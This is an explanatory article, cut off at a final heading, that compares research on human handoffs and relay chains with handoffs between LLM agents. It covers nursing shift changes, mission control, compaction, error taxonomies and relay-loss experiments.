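# Human handoffs as a model for AI agent teams: what research on relay errors shows and how much of it carries over

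## What a handoff is, and why builders of AI agent teams study human ones

A handoff is the passing of a task from one worker to another, with the information, responsibility and authority that go with it. Nurses hand off their patients at the end of a shift, and air traffic controllers hand off an aircraft when it leaves their airspace. Programs built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now also divide long jobs among themselves and pass on unfinished work. Some of their failures resemble those in human workplaces, such as a fact that gets lost, a word that changes meaning along the way, or a task that nobody ends up in charge of. Builders of these systems have therefore turned to research on human teams. It is not obvious that they should, because a language model, unlike a nurse, does not get tired and can read a two-hundred-page transcript in seconds.

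The definition comes from medicine, where people often call a handoff a "handover". Najafi Kalyani, Fereidouni and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Perspectives of Patient Handover among Paramedics and Emergency Department Members* as the sharing of "information, authority and answerability" between individuals and teams.

Suppose a day nurse on a surgical ward goes home at half past seven. One patient had an operation yesterday and has had a slight fever since four o'clock. The laboratory has a blood sample and will report at ten. The day nurse, the sender, gives this information to the night nurse, the receiver. The handoff also transfers responsibility, because the night nurse must now check for the result and is accountable if nobody does. It transfers authority too, because the night nurse may now act on the result, for instance by waking the surgeon on call.

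One of these parts can succeed while another fails. The night nurse may hear every word about the blood sample and still assume that the day nurse has asked a doctor to follow up on the result. Najafi Kalyani and colleagues interviewed 14 paramedics and 11 nurses in the Iranian city of Fasa and found a dispute that a better-worded report on the patient would not have settled. Nurses expected the ambulance crew to stay and help stabilise the patient, while the crew's managers wanted the ambulance free again in under ten minutes.

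Besides transferring a task, handoffs between people teach newcomers, hold a team together, and give someone with fresh eyes a chance to notice a mistake.

### Agents, contexts and pipelines

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work towards a goal in steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop. The model plans a move, the software around it carries out the move (by running a program or editing a file, say), and the model receives the outcome as input for planning its next move. Several agents form a multi-agent system once they can affect what the others do or know. They may send each other messages directly or just share a folder that they all read and write.

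At each step the model works from its context, which is the text of its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened, and the output of its tools. The size of a context is limited. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also warns in its developer documentation that a model recalls details less accurately as its context fills.

A job that runs for many hours can overflow an agent's context. One common answer is compaction, in which the software replaces the long history with a short summary and the same agent carries on. The alternative is to stop the agent and start a new one with an empty context and a handoff note, a message or file describing where the work stands and what comes next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents*, from November 2025, compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing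 of the shift before, and describes looking to human engineers for ideas.

Compaction resembles a handoff. The agent stays the same, but it then depends on a summary, much as a receiver depends on a note. With simple compaction, the agent may later be unable to retrieve anything the summary omits, according to an account of a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair (AI Engineer, 2026). The design in that talk keeps the full record outside the context, where the agent can look things up. A patient's chart serves a similar purpose in hospitals, because it stays on the ward when the nurse goes home.

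In March 2026, Anthropic described a pipeline of three agents: a planner, a coder and a reviewer. Given a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games, the planner writes a specification with 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. The coder takes the features one at a time. Before it writes any code for a round, it agrees with the reviewer on the criteria for finished work; one round had 27. Then the coder builds, and the reviewer clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it. The agents communicate through files, with one agent writing a file and another reading it and replying.

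This handoff has all the parts of the nurses' handoff. The specification contains the information. The coder takes on responsibility for building and the authority to choose the technical means. Anthropic's engineer deliberately kept technical detail out of the planner's specification, concerned that a mistake there would carry over into everything built on it. The reviewer has the authority to reject the work. If any grade falls below a threshold, the round fails and the work goes back to the coder with a written critique.

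Often a main agent gives a piece of work to a subagent, a helper with its own context, without handing over the task itself. The main agent waits for a result, stays responsible for the whole task, and still has the original request. Reid and colleagues found commercial coding tools that work this way, with several subagents working on sub-tasks in parallel.

An agent can instead give the task away. Microsoft's *A Tour of Handoff Orchestration Pattern* (2026) describes a customer service desk for an online shop, where a triage agent can pass a customer to a returns agent, which can pass a suspicious case to a fraud agent. Control moves with each transfer, and the fraud agent can't pass the case on. But every agent in this design sees the full transcript of the conversation.

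When a subagent returns a short summary, detail is lost but the task stays with the same owner. Microsoft's handoff gives the task to a new owner and keeps the detail. A hospital shift change both loses detail and changes the owner, because the night nurse gets a summary and the person who knows the rest goes home. The closest equivalent among agents is one that starts fresh from a handoff note. Research on shift changes is probably most useful for that case, and less useful where the receiver can read everything.

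It is hard to say how common the risky kind of handoff is in practice. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms, including insurers, financial companies and online marketplaces. They found that few had set out to build teams of connected agents, with coding as the main exception. When one agent did route a query to another, it usually passed on all of the original context, which left little room for misunderstanding.

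### Where the human evidence comes from

Most research on human handoffs comes from hospitals, partly because health institutions have made handoffs a priority. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has treated better handoffs as a patient safety goal since 2006, and Najafi Kalyani and colleagues count handoffs among the World Health Organization's top five priorities. Hospitals also have huge numbers of handoffs, errors in them can kill, and researchers can often compare what people said with a written record.

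Other researchers have watched shift changes among flight controllers in space mission control and among operators in process plants such as refineries and power stations, and have watched air traffic controllers pass aircraft between sectors. Psychologists have studied the problem in the laboratory with relay chains, in which one person retells a story to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. These chains measure the loss of content neatly, but only because they leave out the rest of what a handoff involves, including responsibility for what is passed on.

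The large amount of hospital research on handoffs doesn't guarantee its quality. Najafi Kalyani and colleagues cite a review of handoffs from ambulance crews to emergency departments that judged the studies primitive in quality and too few to guide practice. That was in 2017 and concerned only one kind of handoff, but it is a good reason not to treat hospital practice as settled knowledge.

### The claim that human handoffs are a guide

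Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) make the link between human and AI handoffs explicit. They built AgentAsk, a small module that inserts clarifying questions between agents. To learn what the questions should be about, they audited 824 execution logs, which record what agents did and wrote to each other during a task. Annotators labelled each message from one agent to another and sorted the errors into four types. Their agreement was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Lin and colleagues later counted the same types on five standard benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and got somewhat different results.

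| Type of error | What goes wrong | Share of errors in the audit | Share of errors on the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | The message lacks a detail that the receiver needs | 29.1% | 36.8% |
| Referential drift | A name, pronoun or symbol comes to stand for different things | 27.3% | 20.7% |
| Signal corruption | A wrong fact, unit or intermediate result goes forward as true | 36.8% | 30.9% |
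| Capability gap | The work reaches an agent whose role does not fit it | 6.8% | 11.6% |

In Lin and colleagues' example of the data gap, an agent passes on a plan for a function that extends a word into a palindrome. The plan assumes that the input is never empty and includes no handling for an empty one, so the resulting code would crash if it received one. Their example of referential drift is a puzzle about two children, Tank and Emma, who collect Easter eggs over two rounds. The sender uses T and E for their totals, allows itself to drop the numbers that mark the round, and then ties "20 less than in the first round" to Emma's first total instead of Tank's. Carrying that mistake through gives 200 eggs left for the other hunters instead of the correct 220.

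In the example of a corrupted result, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. The sender calculates Tuesday's reading as a quarter of the whole book, so it passes on "50 pages left" when 60 are left. In the example of a capability gap, an agent in the role of an economist reports that a tree has grown for "2 years" when the answer wanted was 21 metres. This second example is not strong, because the question read "How long has the tree grown", and that wording may have contributed to the error as much as the economist did.

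The book example matters more for a comparison with people, because the sender had the number wrong before the handoff and would have had it wrong working alone. The handoff added to the problem because the receiver took the number as given and built on it. Signal corruption is the largest class in the audit, so more than a third of the audit's errors may have begun in one agent's work and only been passed on in the handoff.

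The percentages add up to 100, so they give each type's share of the errors, not how often handoffs fail. Lin and colleagues do not say which systems or models produced the logs. On the benchmarks, missing data overtook corrupted results, which suggests that the mix of errors depends a good deal on the tasks.

Lin and colleagues use the audit to draw up rules for a good handoff: check each message for the four problems, repair a problem at its source, and interrupt only when necessary. They credit these rules to theory of human collaboration, including relational coordination, an account of teamwork that stresses timely communication, shared goals and mutual respect. That link to human teamwork still has to be tested, and the audit cannot test it because it contains no human handoffs. The paper's parallels with people (the brief that omits a constraint, the spreadsheet with a faulty formula)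 are plausible, but they are only illustrations.

### A broader taxonomy, and its age

The best-known catalogue of failures in agent teams is broader. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* as the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). They developed it by closely analysing 150 traces, or records of runs, and the full dataset holds more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks for building agent teams. MAST groups 14 failure modes into three categories. System design issues include agents disobeying the task specification or losing the conversation history. Inter-agent misalignment includes failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's contributions. Task verification covers mistakes in checking the work. Cemri and colleagues also draw on theory about human organisations.

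The MAST study by Cemri and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, which newer models have long since replaced, and a weakness in one model can disappear in the next. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, so fresh starts with a handoff note became essential. Claude Opus 4.5 largely did not do this, and Anthropic's engineer removed the fresh starts from the system described above.

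*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that MAST's traces came from systems in which the agents shared a workspace and a coordinating program. Some of MAST's failure modes, such as losing conversation history, depend on that shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

The categories still apply to newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used them to compare failed and successful runs by three such models. Incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones for Gemini 3 Flash, 83% and 43% for Kimi K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. Needless repetition of steps was also common, but for Gemini 3 Flash it was nearly as common in successful runs (59%) as in failed ones (71%).

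A frequent error, then, is not necessarily a harmful one. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found the same in debates, where several agents answer one question and revise their answers after seeing each other's. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both failed and successful debates, while failures to recover from an error appeared in 94% of failed debates and 37% of successful ones. A debate is not a handoff, so these numbers may not carry over. But the AgentAsk audit reports how common its four error types are without making this comparison, so it doesn't show which type does the most damage.

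### When a human finding carries over

A finding about human handoffs carries over to agents when agents show the same failure, for the same cause, and the same remedy helps. Comparisons with human teams most easily skip the condition about cause, and the interviews from Fasa show why it matters. Nurses and paramedics there described handing over patients amid shouting and screaming, with about ten people crowded around a stretcher. Najafi Kalyani and colleagues recommend setting aside a special place for the handoff. Agents also lose facts at handoffs, but noise isn't the cause, so a quiet room wouldn't help them. The closest equivalent for an agent may be an overfull context. Clearing it might help in the same way, but no study of emergency departments can establish that.

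Reid and colleagues think that much of organisational practice extends to agents, such as narrow permissions, audit trails, and the rule that nobody both initiates and approves an important action, but that some of its assumptions do not. The threat of dismissal or a lawsuit helps to keep people careful with work they have taken over, but it has no such effect on an agent that may exist for only ten minutes. Many agents may also run on a single model and share its flaws, so they can all make the same mistake at once, which rarely happens among employees who think independently.

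A remedy borrowed from people can still work on agents, but for a different reason. If it does, a builder should use it, but the evidence for it is the experiment on agents, even though the idea came from hospitals.

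## How much content survives a chain of relays

The easiest thing to measure about a handoff is how many facts arrive. Researchers write down a set of facts, send it along a relay chain, and count how many reach the end. They have done this with nurses, doctors, students and language models. With both people and models, some chains lost nearly everything and others almost nothing.

### Spoken and written handoffs between people

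Pothier and colleagues (2005) ran a pilot study of nursing handoffs with simulated patients, comparing speech alone, speech while the receiver took notes, and a typed sheet that already held all the information. According to *Clinical Handover Literature Review* (Wong, Yee and Turner, 2008), no information survived three handoffs by speech alone. With notes, 31% of the data still arrived correctly after five handoffs, and the typed sheet lost very little.

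Bhabra, Mackeith, Pothier and colleagues made the same comparison with junior doctors in *An Experimental Comparison of Handover Methods* (2007). The doctors passed information about 12 simulated patients through five handoffs in a row. After the fifth, 2.5% of the facts remained with speech alone, 85.5% with notes and 99% with a printed sheet.

The study was small and artificial. It used twelve simulated patients, and the doctors had no busy ward around them and no real patients whose condition could jog their memory. The printed sheet did well only because it was complete and correct from the start, and on a ward somebody would have to keep it updated.

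Later citations of these figures sometimes omit these limits. The Royal College of Physicians' *Acute care toolkit 1* (2011) presents them as what happens over "a typical weekend" with up to five shift changes, although Bhabra and colleagues did not study weekends. It also attributes the 99% to "a standardised proforma", a form that a tired doctor would have to fill in, when the result came from a sheet with the answers already printed on it.

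With note-taking, 31% of the content survived in one experiment and 85.5% in the other after the same number of handoffs. Nurses and doctors may take notes differently, or the researchers may have used different scoring. With samples this small, a few poor note-takers could explain much of the gap. The ranking of the three methods is more reliable than the exact percentages, and it matters in practice because handoffs by speech alone were common. In a survey by the Royal College of Physicians in April 2010, half of the handoffs during emergency medical admissions had no written part.

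To compare results for five handoffs with results for one, suppose that every handoff keeps the same fraction *r* of what reaches it. Five handoffs then keep *r*⁵, so *r* is the fifth root of the final share. For Bhabra and colleagues, this gives about 48% per handoff with speech alone, 97% with notes and 99.8% with the printed sheet. For Pothier's nurses with notes, it gives 79%. The gap between 79% and 97% per handoff grows to a gap between 31% and 85.5% after five handoffs.

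There are good reasons to doubt the assumption of a constant rate. The first receiver hears about 12 patients, far more than anyone can hold in mind. The fifth receiver in a purely spoken chain hears only the few facts that are left and can probably remember them all, so the loss should slow down. If the less memorable facts are lost first, those that remain are also easier to remember than average. Pothier's spoken chain doesn't fit a constant rate of 48% either. Keeping 48% at each handoff would leave 11% after three, but Pothier's nurses had nothing left.

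### What people drop, and how they reshape the rest

Psychologists were studying relay chains long before hospitals were. In *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method he called serial reproduction. One person read a text twice and, after a break, wrote it down from memory. The next person did the same with that version.

Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his English participants found strange. The story became shorter and more conventional as it passed along the chain. Participants dropped names and odd details and replaced others with more familiar ones. Canoes became boats, and hunting seals became fishing. Participants also left out supernatural events that made no sense to an English reader, or gave those events ordinary explanations.

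In *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), Gordon Allport and Leo Postman reported that spoken chains lost about 70% of the details after five or six retellings, even with almost no delay between them. The steepest loss came at the start, and accounts changed little once they were short, which is direct evidence against a constant rate of loss.

Bartlett's explanation was that people remember a general impression of a text and a few details, and rebuild the rest from what they know of the world. The next person can't tell the rebuilt parts from the original ones and treats both as the text. The longer the chain, the more the result reflects the participants' shared expectations rather than the original.

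In *Iterated Learning* (2007), Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky showed this without using a story. Each volunteer saw examples of how one quantity depended on another, then predicted new cases. Those predictions became the next volunteer's examples. Some chains began with a rising line, others with a falling line, a curve or random points. Within nine volunteers, most chains had arrived at a rising straight line, apparently because people expect that relationship when they have little else to go on.

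Counting the facts that survive misses part of this damage. When a seal hunt turns into a fishing trip, a wrong detail replaces the original, so the receiver has no gap to notice.

### What senders leave out in a real hospital

Real handoffs seldom form a chain that starts from a single text. *Completeness of the operating room to intensive care unit handover* (Dusse, Pütz and colleagues, 2021) studied single handoffs at a German teaching hospital. An observer watched 97 handoffs in which an anaesthetist passed a patient to an intensive care doctor and nurse after surgery. The observer used a 55-item checklist to record what the anaesthetist mentioned, then compared this with the patient's file. The average handoff lasted 2 minutes and 26 seconds, and the shortest lasted 15 seconds.

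The anaesthetists mentioned some kinds of information far more often than others. They mentioned transfused blood products in 96% of cases, complications during the operation in 94% and the operation itself in 82%. They mentioned allergies in 42%, gave a complete account of existing diseases in 23%, and mentioned long-term medication in 6%. They mentioned liver disease every time but never mentioned chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a more common condition that affects the lungs and can make it harder to take a patient off a ventilator.

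Dusse and colleagues suggest that the anaesthetist may not think common illnesses worth mentioning because intensive care staff deal with them routinely, and may leave out medication because the receiving doctor can find it in the file. If so, much of the loss was deliberate. But the observer recorded only whether an item was mentioned, so the study cannot separate deliberate omissions from forgetting.

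Handoffs of less than two minutes covered 24% of the items, those of two to three minutes 40%, and longer ones 48%. We can't infer from this how much an extra minute would help, because an anaesthetist who intends to say more will also take longer. Dusse and colleagues also blame interruptions, which occurred in 34% of the handoffs, although they found no measurable effect in their own regression.

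Across all 97 handoffs, these figures average about 37%. That is lower than the 48% per handoff for Bhabra's doctors with speech alone, but the two numbers measure different things because Bhabra's doctors were trying to pass on everything and the anaesthetists were not. On the 55-item list, the ideal is to mention every item, but Dusse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how completeness affects patients.

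Losses look smaller when a study counts only required information. Ye and colleagues (2007) studied shift changes in three Australian emergency departments and found that required information was missing in 15.4% of cases, according to Wong and colleagues. Information left out of a spoken handoff is also often available in writing. Sexton and colleagues (2004) recorded 23 nursing handoffs and found that only 5.9% of the content was information that the ward's existing documents had no place for.

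### What a receiver cannot get back

The file matters so much because a receiver who has only the message cannot recover what the message has lost. Information theory states this exactly in the data processing inequality. Let Y be what the last receiver needs to know, M₀ the original text, M₁ the first message, and so on up to the last message, M_L. Suppose that each sender works only from the message before, with no other source of information about Y. Then

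I(Y; M₀) ≥ I(Y; M₁) ≥ … ≥ I(Y; M_L).

Here I(Y; M) is the mutual information between Y and M, which measures how much reading M reduces uncertainty about Y. It equals H(Y) − H(Y | M), where H(Y) is the uncertainty before reading M and H(Y | M) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Rewriting a message can keep or lose information about Y, but cannot add any.

For example, a patient may be taking 5, 10, 20 or 40 milligrams of a drug, all equally likely. Knowing the exact dose takes 2 bits of information, the answers to two yes-or-no questions. If the first nurse writes "a low dose" for anything under 15 milligrams, the note keeps only 1 of those bits. Later nurses can't do better than an even guess between 5 and 10, however carefully they read it.

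Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, work out what such losses cost the last receiver. They score that receiver's forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, so that a confident mistake costs a lot. For an ideal forecaster, the total cost of the chain is then a sum with one term for each relay:

I(Y; M₀ | M₁) + I(Y; M₁ | M₂) + … + I(Y; M_L₋₁ | M_L).

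Each term is the information about Y lost between a relay's incoming and outgoing messages. No term can be negative, so later relays cannot recover what an earlier one lost.

The inequality allows for relays that lose nothing, and a chain of any length preserves everything if each relay copies the message perfectly. As Ao and colleagues point out, a long chain that keeps the relevant information can do better than a short one that compresses it badly. The inequality also does not set a rate of loss.

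The inequality also stops applying once the receiver has another source. A nurse can look up the dose in the chart, and an agent can open the original file or run a test on the code. An agent that only rereads the message it received gains no new information about Y. It may still use the message better on rereading, because the inequality limits what an ideal reader could extract, and real readers miss things. A short summary can therefore help a real receiver even though it contains less information than the full transcript.

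A receiver can also guess. If doctors usually start patients on 5 milligrams, 5 is a sensible reading of "a low dose" and will often be right. Bartlett's participants repaired the story in much the same way. Such repairs fail for unusual patients, who are often the ones it is most important to describe in the handoff.

### Agents that have to copy

In principle, a language model could pass on a message forever without loss. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) measured how close real models come to this. A program generated short work briefs about software migration, incident response or logistics. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as who owns a task, when it is due or which actions are forbidden. The first agent received the brief and had to write out the complete handoff again. Each later agent had to do the same from the previous agent's message alone, for six relays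 in all.

Zeng scored each message by having a strong model read it and answer twelve questions, then having a program compare the answers with the original facts. The facts were invented, so the model could not answer from general knowledge. Zeng ran the chains with a strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, and with a small one, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each chain used one of five message formats.

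| Format | What a message looks like | Strong model: facts correct after six relays | Small model: percentage points lost between the first and sixth relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free prose | Ordinary text, no further instruction | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| Precise prose | Ordinary text, with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word | 100% | 14.5 |
| JSON | A data format, here with six fixed headings such as "people" and "prohibitions" | 99.7% | 4.7 |
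| Triples | Lines of subject, relation and object | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Key-value | Lines with a label and a value, the labels chosen freely | 97.7% | 14.2 |

The strong model lost almost nothing. The table shows its results on the 50 briefs that both models relayed. On the full set of 100, it kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format, and the worst format lost an average of about a third of a fact per brief after six relays. Most of the loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief into the format, and later agents copied what they received. The exception was free prose, which continued to lose facts very slowly along the chain.

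Zeng also gave the strong model a modest extra task. In 60 of the briefs, each agent first had to explain which part of the handoff was most urgent, and a program removed this explanation before passing the message on. The messages became 24% to 53% longer, depending on the format, but the share of correct facts after six relays changed by less than two percentage points.

The small model did much worse. After six relays it had kept between 61% and 82% of the facts, depending on the format. Only 1% of its JSON messages had invalid syntax, so messages with the wrong content were usually still well formed, which would make the loss harder to spot.

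When the small model lost facts depended on the format. Precise prose was easy to write and kept 96% of the facts at the first relay, but it kept losing them and ended at 82%. JSON was hard to write and kept only 80% at the first relay, but then lost little and ended at about 75%. Zeng suggests that JSON's fixed headings protect each fact by giving it a stable place when the next agent rewrites the message. The key-value format supports this idea, because it had no fixed headings and lost three times as much as JSON after an equally poor start. But JSON was the only format with fixed headings, so the real reason could be the small model's familiarity with JSON from its training.

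The small model's result with precise prose comes to about 97% per relay when spread evenly over six relays, the same rate as Bhabra's doctors with notes. The tasks differ too much to rank the two, but even a model small enough to run on a home computer does far better than people who rely on speech.

Zeng also tested what happens to a fact that is already wrong. After the third relay of the small model's chains, a program replaced the name of a task's owner with a plausible wrong name, such as "Hassan Petrov" for "Felix Okafor". Each chain then split into two branches, one with the error and one without, and both ran for three more relays. The test covers only the 164 of 200 chains that still contained the right name after the third relay.

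The wrong name survived to the end in 83% to 100% of the chains, depending on the format, and the right name survived in 86% to 100% of the branches without the error. Copying preserved errors about as well as correct facts, and the format that lost the most facts was also the most likely to lose the error. Zeng found no sign that the wrong name damaged the other eleven facts, but the test was not precise enough to rule out moderate damage, and in free prose it could have missed a loss of up to 13 percentage points.

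In this test, nothing else in the brief depended on the owner's name, so the error had little chance to spread and no agent could have noticed it. A wrong deadline that contradicts another date in the same brief might do more harm, or might give an agent the chance to correct it.

People who copy written notes pass on errors too. Arora and colleagues (2007) compared the handoff notes of American junior doctors with the medication lists in 165 patients' charts. According to Wong and colleagues, 27% of the medication entries differed between the two, and 63% of the original errors lasted beyond the first day.

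Zeng's result for strong models looks solid within its limits. A partial repeat with a second strong model, scored by searching for the exact wording of each fact, gave a similar pattern. But the briefs were short, dense and orderly, and the task explicitly required every agent to pass on everything, whereas most real handoff notes have to leave things out.

### Agents that have to select or analyse

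In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave their agents a different task, which was to share "the important parts" of a message with the next agent. The starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city renovating three libraries, and it contained 26 facts. They ran 100 chains of 100 relays each with Gemini 3.0 Flash.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts (34%) survived 100 relays, and the text shrank to about 50 words. Nearly all of the loss happened in the first 20 relays, after which about nine facts remained and the messages hardly changed. A constant rate of loss would describe this very badly. Each relay would have to keep 98.9% of the facts to end with 8.8, and that would leave about 21 facts after 20 relays.

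The agents lost some kinds of facts much sooner than others. The city's name survived in every chain, but half of the quotations, percentages and cautious phrases were lost within one to three relays. Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked one more agent to write up the last message for a human reader, and the number of facts stayed the same. We would expect this from the data processing inequality, because the agent had no other source.

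What an agent dropped also depended on what else was in the message. Another experiment used a debate about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family houses. The environmental argument for the change kept 34% of its key points after 100 relays when it was sent alone, but 14% when it was sent with three other arguments. Agents compare points when choosing what to keep, so they can drop a fact because the message also contains something more striking.

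The agents also changed the content they kept. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very cautious to absolutely certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the versions began between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended close to 4.4. A balanced text about data privacy began with three points of view and ended with fewer than one on average, and the agents added numbered lists to it.

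This movement from both ends towards the middle may differ less from what happens in human chains than Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest. They say information in human chains usually degrades in one direction, but the volunteers studied by Kalish and colleagues also started from opposite ends and arrived at the same line. In both cases the chain seems to end up at whatever its members tend to produce by default.

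Ao and colleagues report the largest drop. They used 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions for language models. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own, 41.2% with the work split between two agents, 43.5% with three, and 22.5% with five, which is slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing. o4-mini fell from 89.9% on its own to 37.0% with three agents.

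The instructions explain much of this. In the version with three agents, the first agent wrote two or three paragraphs about what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, but was told not to answer it. The second agent saw only this analysis and had to reason about the answer options, and the third saw only the second agent's reasoning and had to pick a letter. The first agent was not told to copy out the question or the options, so a later agent might have to choose between A, B, C and D without knowing what they stood for.

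Ao and colleagues also tried having the first agent write down only its estimated probability for each of the four answers. On a subset of 50 questions, three agents scored 75.2% this way, against 58.1% with prose. The number of relays was the same, so the collapse came largely from what the messages contained. But the two versions differed in more than format, because an agent that sends probabilities has in effect answered the question, which the first agent in the prose version was not allowed to do.

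These three studies appear to conflict. Zeng's strong model kept more than 97% of the facts after six relays. Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents lost two thirds of them, and Ao and colleagues' agents did no better than chance after five stages. Zeng attributes the conflict with Ao and colleagues to the difference between copying a text and transforming it. An agent that copies has a clear standard, which is to pass on every fact unchanged. An agent that selects has to decide what matters, often without information about what the next agent needs. An agent that analyses produces a new text, and the old one survives only where the analysis repeats it.

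Chain length can't explain the difference. Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains were much longer than Zeng's, but quotations and percentages disappeared within the first few relays, fewer than Zeng's six. Model quality isn't an obvious explanation either, since GPT-4.1 mini answered nine out of ten questions correctly when it could read them.

Even so, the explanation is an inference from experiments that used different models, texts and scoring. None of the three studies tested it directly by giving a single model Zeng's briefs and changing only the instruction, from passing on everything to passing on the important parts. Zeng's test with the extra analysis comes closest, and it suggests that analysis does no harm as long as the agent also copies the whole message.

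### Whether limited memory explains the losses

Limited memory is probably the main reason content is lost in the human chains. A person can keep only a few unrelated items in mind at once, and a spoken handoff of 12 patients far exceeds that. Taking notes helps because it puts the facts on paper, and with a printed sheet nobody has to remember them at all.

An agent that receives a short message is like the doctor with the printed sheet, because it has the whole message in its context while it writes and does not need to remember anything. The near-perfect copying by Zeng's strong model is therefore expected. The 2.5% figure from Bhabra's spoken chain does not carry over to this case, so it is not a reason to expect agents to forget short messages.

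Zeng's small model lost facts even with the whole message in front of it. Twelve facts come nowhere near filling its context, so lack of room can't be the reason. The model seems to have trouble rewriting accurately rather than remembering. Telling it to be exact helped. Measured by exact wording, precise prose kept 81.5% of the facts after six relays, compared with 70.7% for free prose.

Ghafouri and Ferrara's agents did not forget anything either, since each could see every fact it left out. The German anaesthetists presumably knew about many of the illnesses they did not mention. Both the humans and the AI agents may well have failed because the sender has to judge what matters to someone else. But the anaesthetists mentioned liver disease every time because it was unusual, while the agents tended to keep the general outline of the story and drop the details.

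Compaction brings back something like limited memory, because a summary shorter than the history has to leave things out. The 34% from the library article does not estimate how much compaction keeps, because those agents did not know what their successors would use the text for, while an agent summarising its own coding task knows a good deal about what comes next. But the agent can only keep what it has recorded. The chains in these experiments all began with a finished text, whereas a worker in the middle of a difficult job also has conclusions that nobody has written down yet.

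## Handing over work that is not yet understood

A receiver may lack a piece of knowledge because the sender left it out or had not worked it out yet. Suppose a patient's fever started an hour after the first dose of a new drug. If the day nurse suspects the drug but forgets to mention it, a checklist might have served as a reminder. If the day nurse has not connected the two events, a checklist can't produce the suspicion. The night nurse could still make the connection, but only by knowing both times, and the day nurse has no special reason to mention when the patient took the drug.

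In real work it is hard to tell which of the two happened, because nobody else can see what the sender knew. The question does not arise in chains that start from a complete list of facts, so researchers have to study it in people or agents who are still finding something out.

### How flight controllers take over an unsolved problem

Patterson and Woods observed 16 handoffs at NASA's mission control in Houston during one shuttle flight (*Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, 2001). The incoming controllers started preparing long before anyone briefed them. They checked in on their part of the shuttle even while off duty, and on arrival they first read the log of recent events (Ohio State University, *Uniting Computers, People at Mission Control*, 1998). They also looked through the flight plan, glanced at the displays and listened to the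 audio channels on which controllers talk to each other (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, 2004).

The two shifts overlapped for an hour, but the briefing took only five to ten minutes. The incoming controllers asked open questions such as "What's going on?" Of the 75 questions the researchers recorded, eight were checks for mistakes ("Do you know that for sure?"). The others served to raise a topic, get more detail or confirm that the controller had understood.

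The controllers also learned a problem's history along with its current state. In Woods's example, a 1990s computer could display the current cabin pressure but could not flag that it had been fluctuating oddly. An outgoing controller could also report that something had happened "and we don't know why", so the receiver at least knew that the question was open.

*How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands* (Woods and Patterson, 2000) describes a space shuttle problem with this kind of long history. A few minutes after launch, a controller noticed an unexpected drop in hydraulic fluid in one of the shuttle's auxiliary power units. The team calculated that the leak was too slow to require an abort, then changed the order in which the astronauts would shut down the units to learn more about the fault. Controllers and engineers then met several times to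 discuss what the leak meant for docking with the Mir space station and for the return to Earth, and some questions that had seemed settled came up again. Someone who took over halfway through and knew only the current fluid level would not know why the shutdown order had changed.

Outgoing controllers also passed on their team's position on decisions that might come up again. One believed a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during the return, so the shuttle would not depend on a possibly faulty system. Patterson and colleagues point out that the incoming controller could then defend this recommendation if someone reopened the decision.

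The observations cover only five controllers and include no comparison group without the log, so they can't show how much reading it helped. Woods also says the researchers studied NASA partly because it already did this well.

Some experimental evidence suggests that a written note is a poor way to pass on half-finished work. In *Passing the Baton*, Parke, Hobbs and Kanki asked 50 volunteers to replace corroded nuts and washers on sets of bolts. Each shift lasted ten minutes, too short to finish a repair, and the volunteers then had five minutes to prepare the handoff. With written notes alone, an average of 6.2 bolts out of eight ended up with errors. When the two workers could also talk face to face, the average fell to 3.5. With no message, it was 4.8, because receivers could learn something from how the parts lay on the bench.

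This doesn't show that notes do harm, because the difference between notes and no message was not statistically significant. People without notes may also have done better by starting fewer repairs, since only bolts that somebody had worked on could count as errors. But the volunteers who had only paper wrote the longest notes, and the notes had no visible benefit.

### People who learn a game in turns

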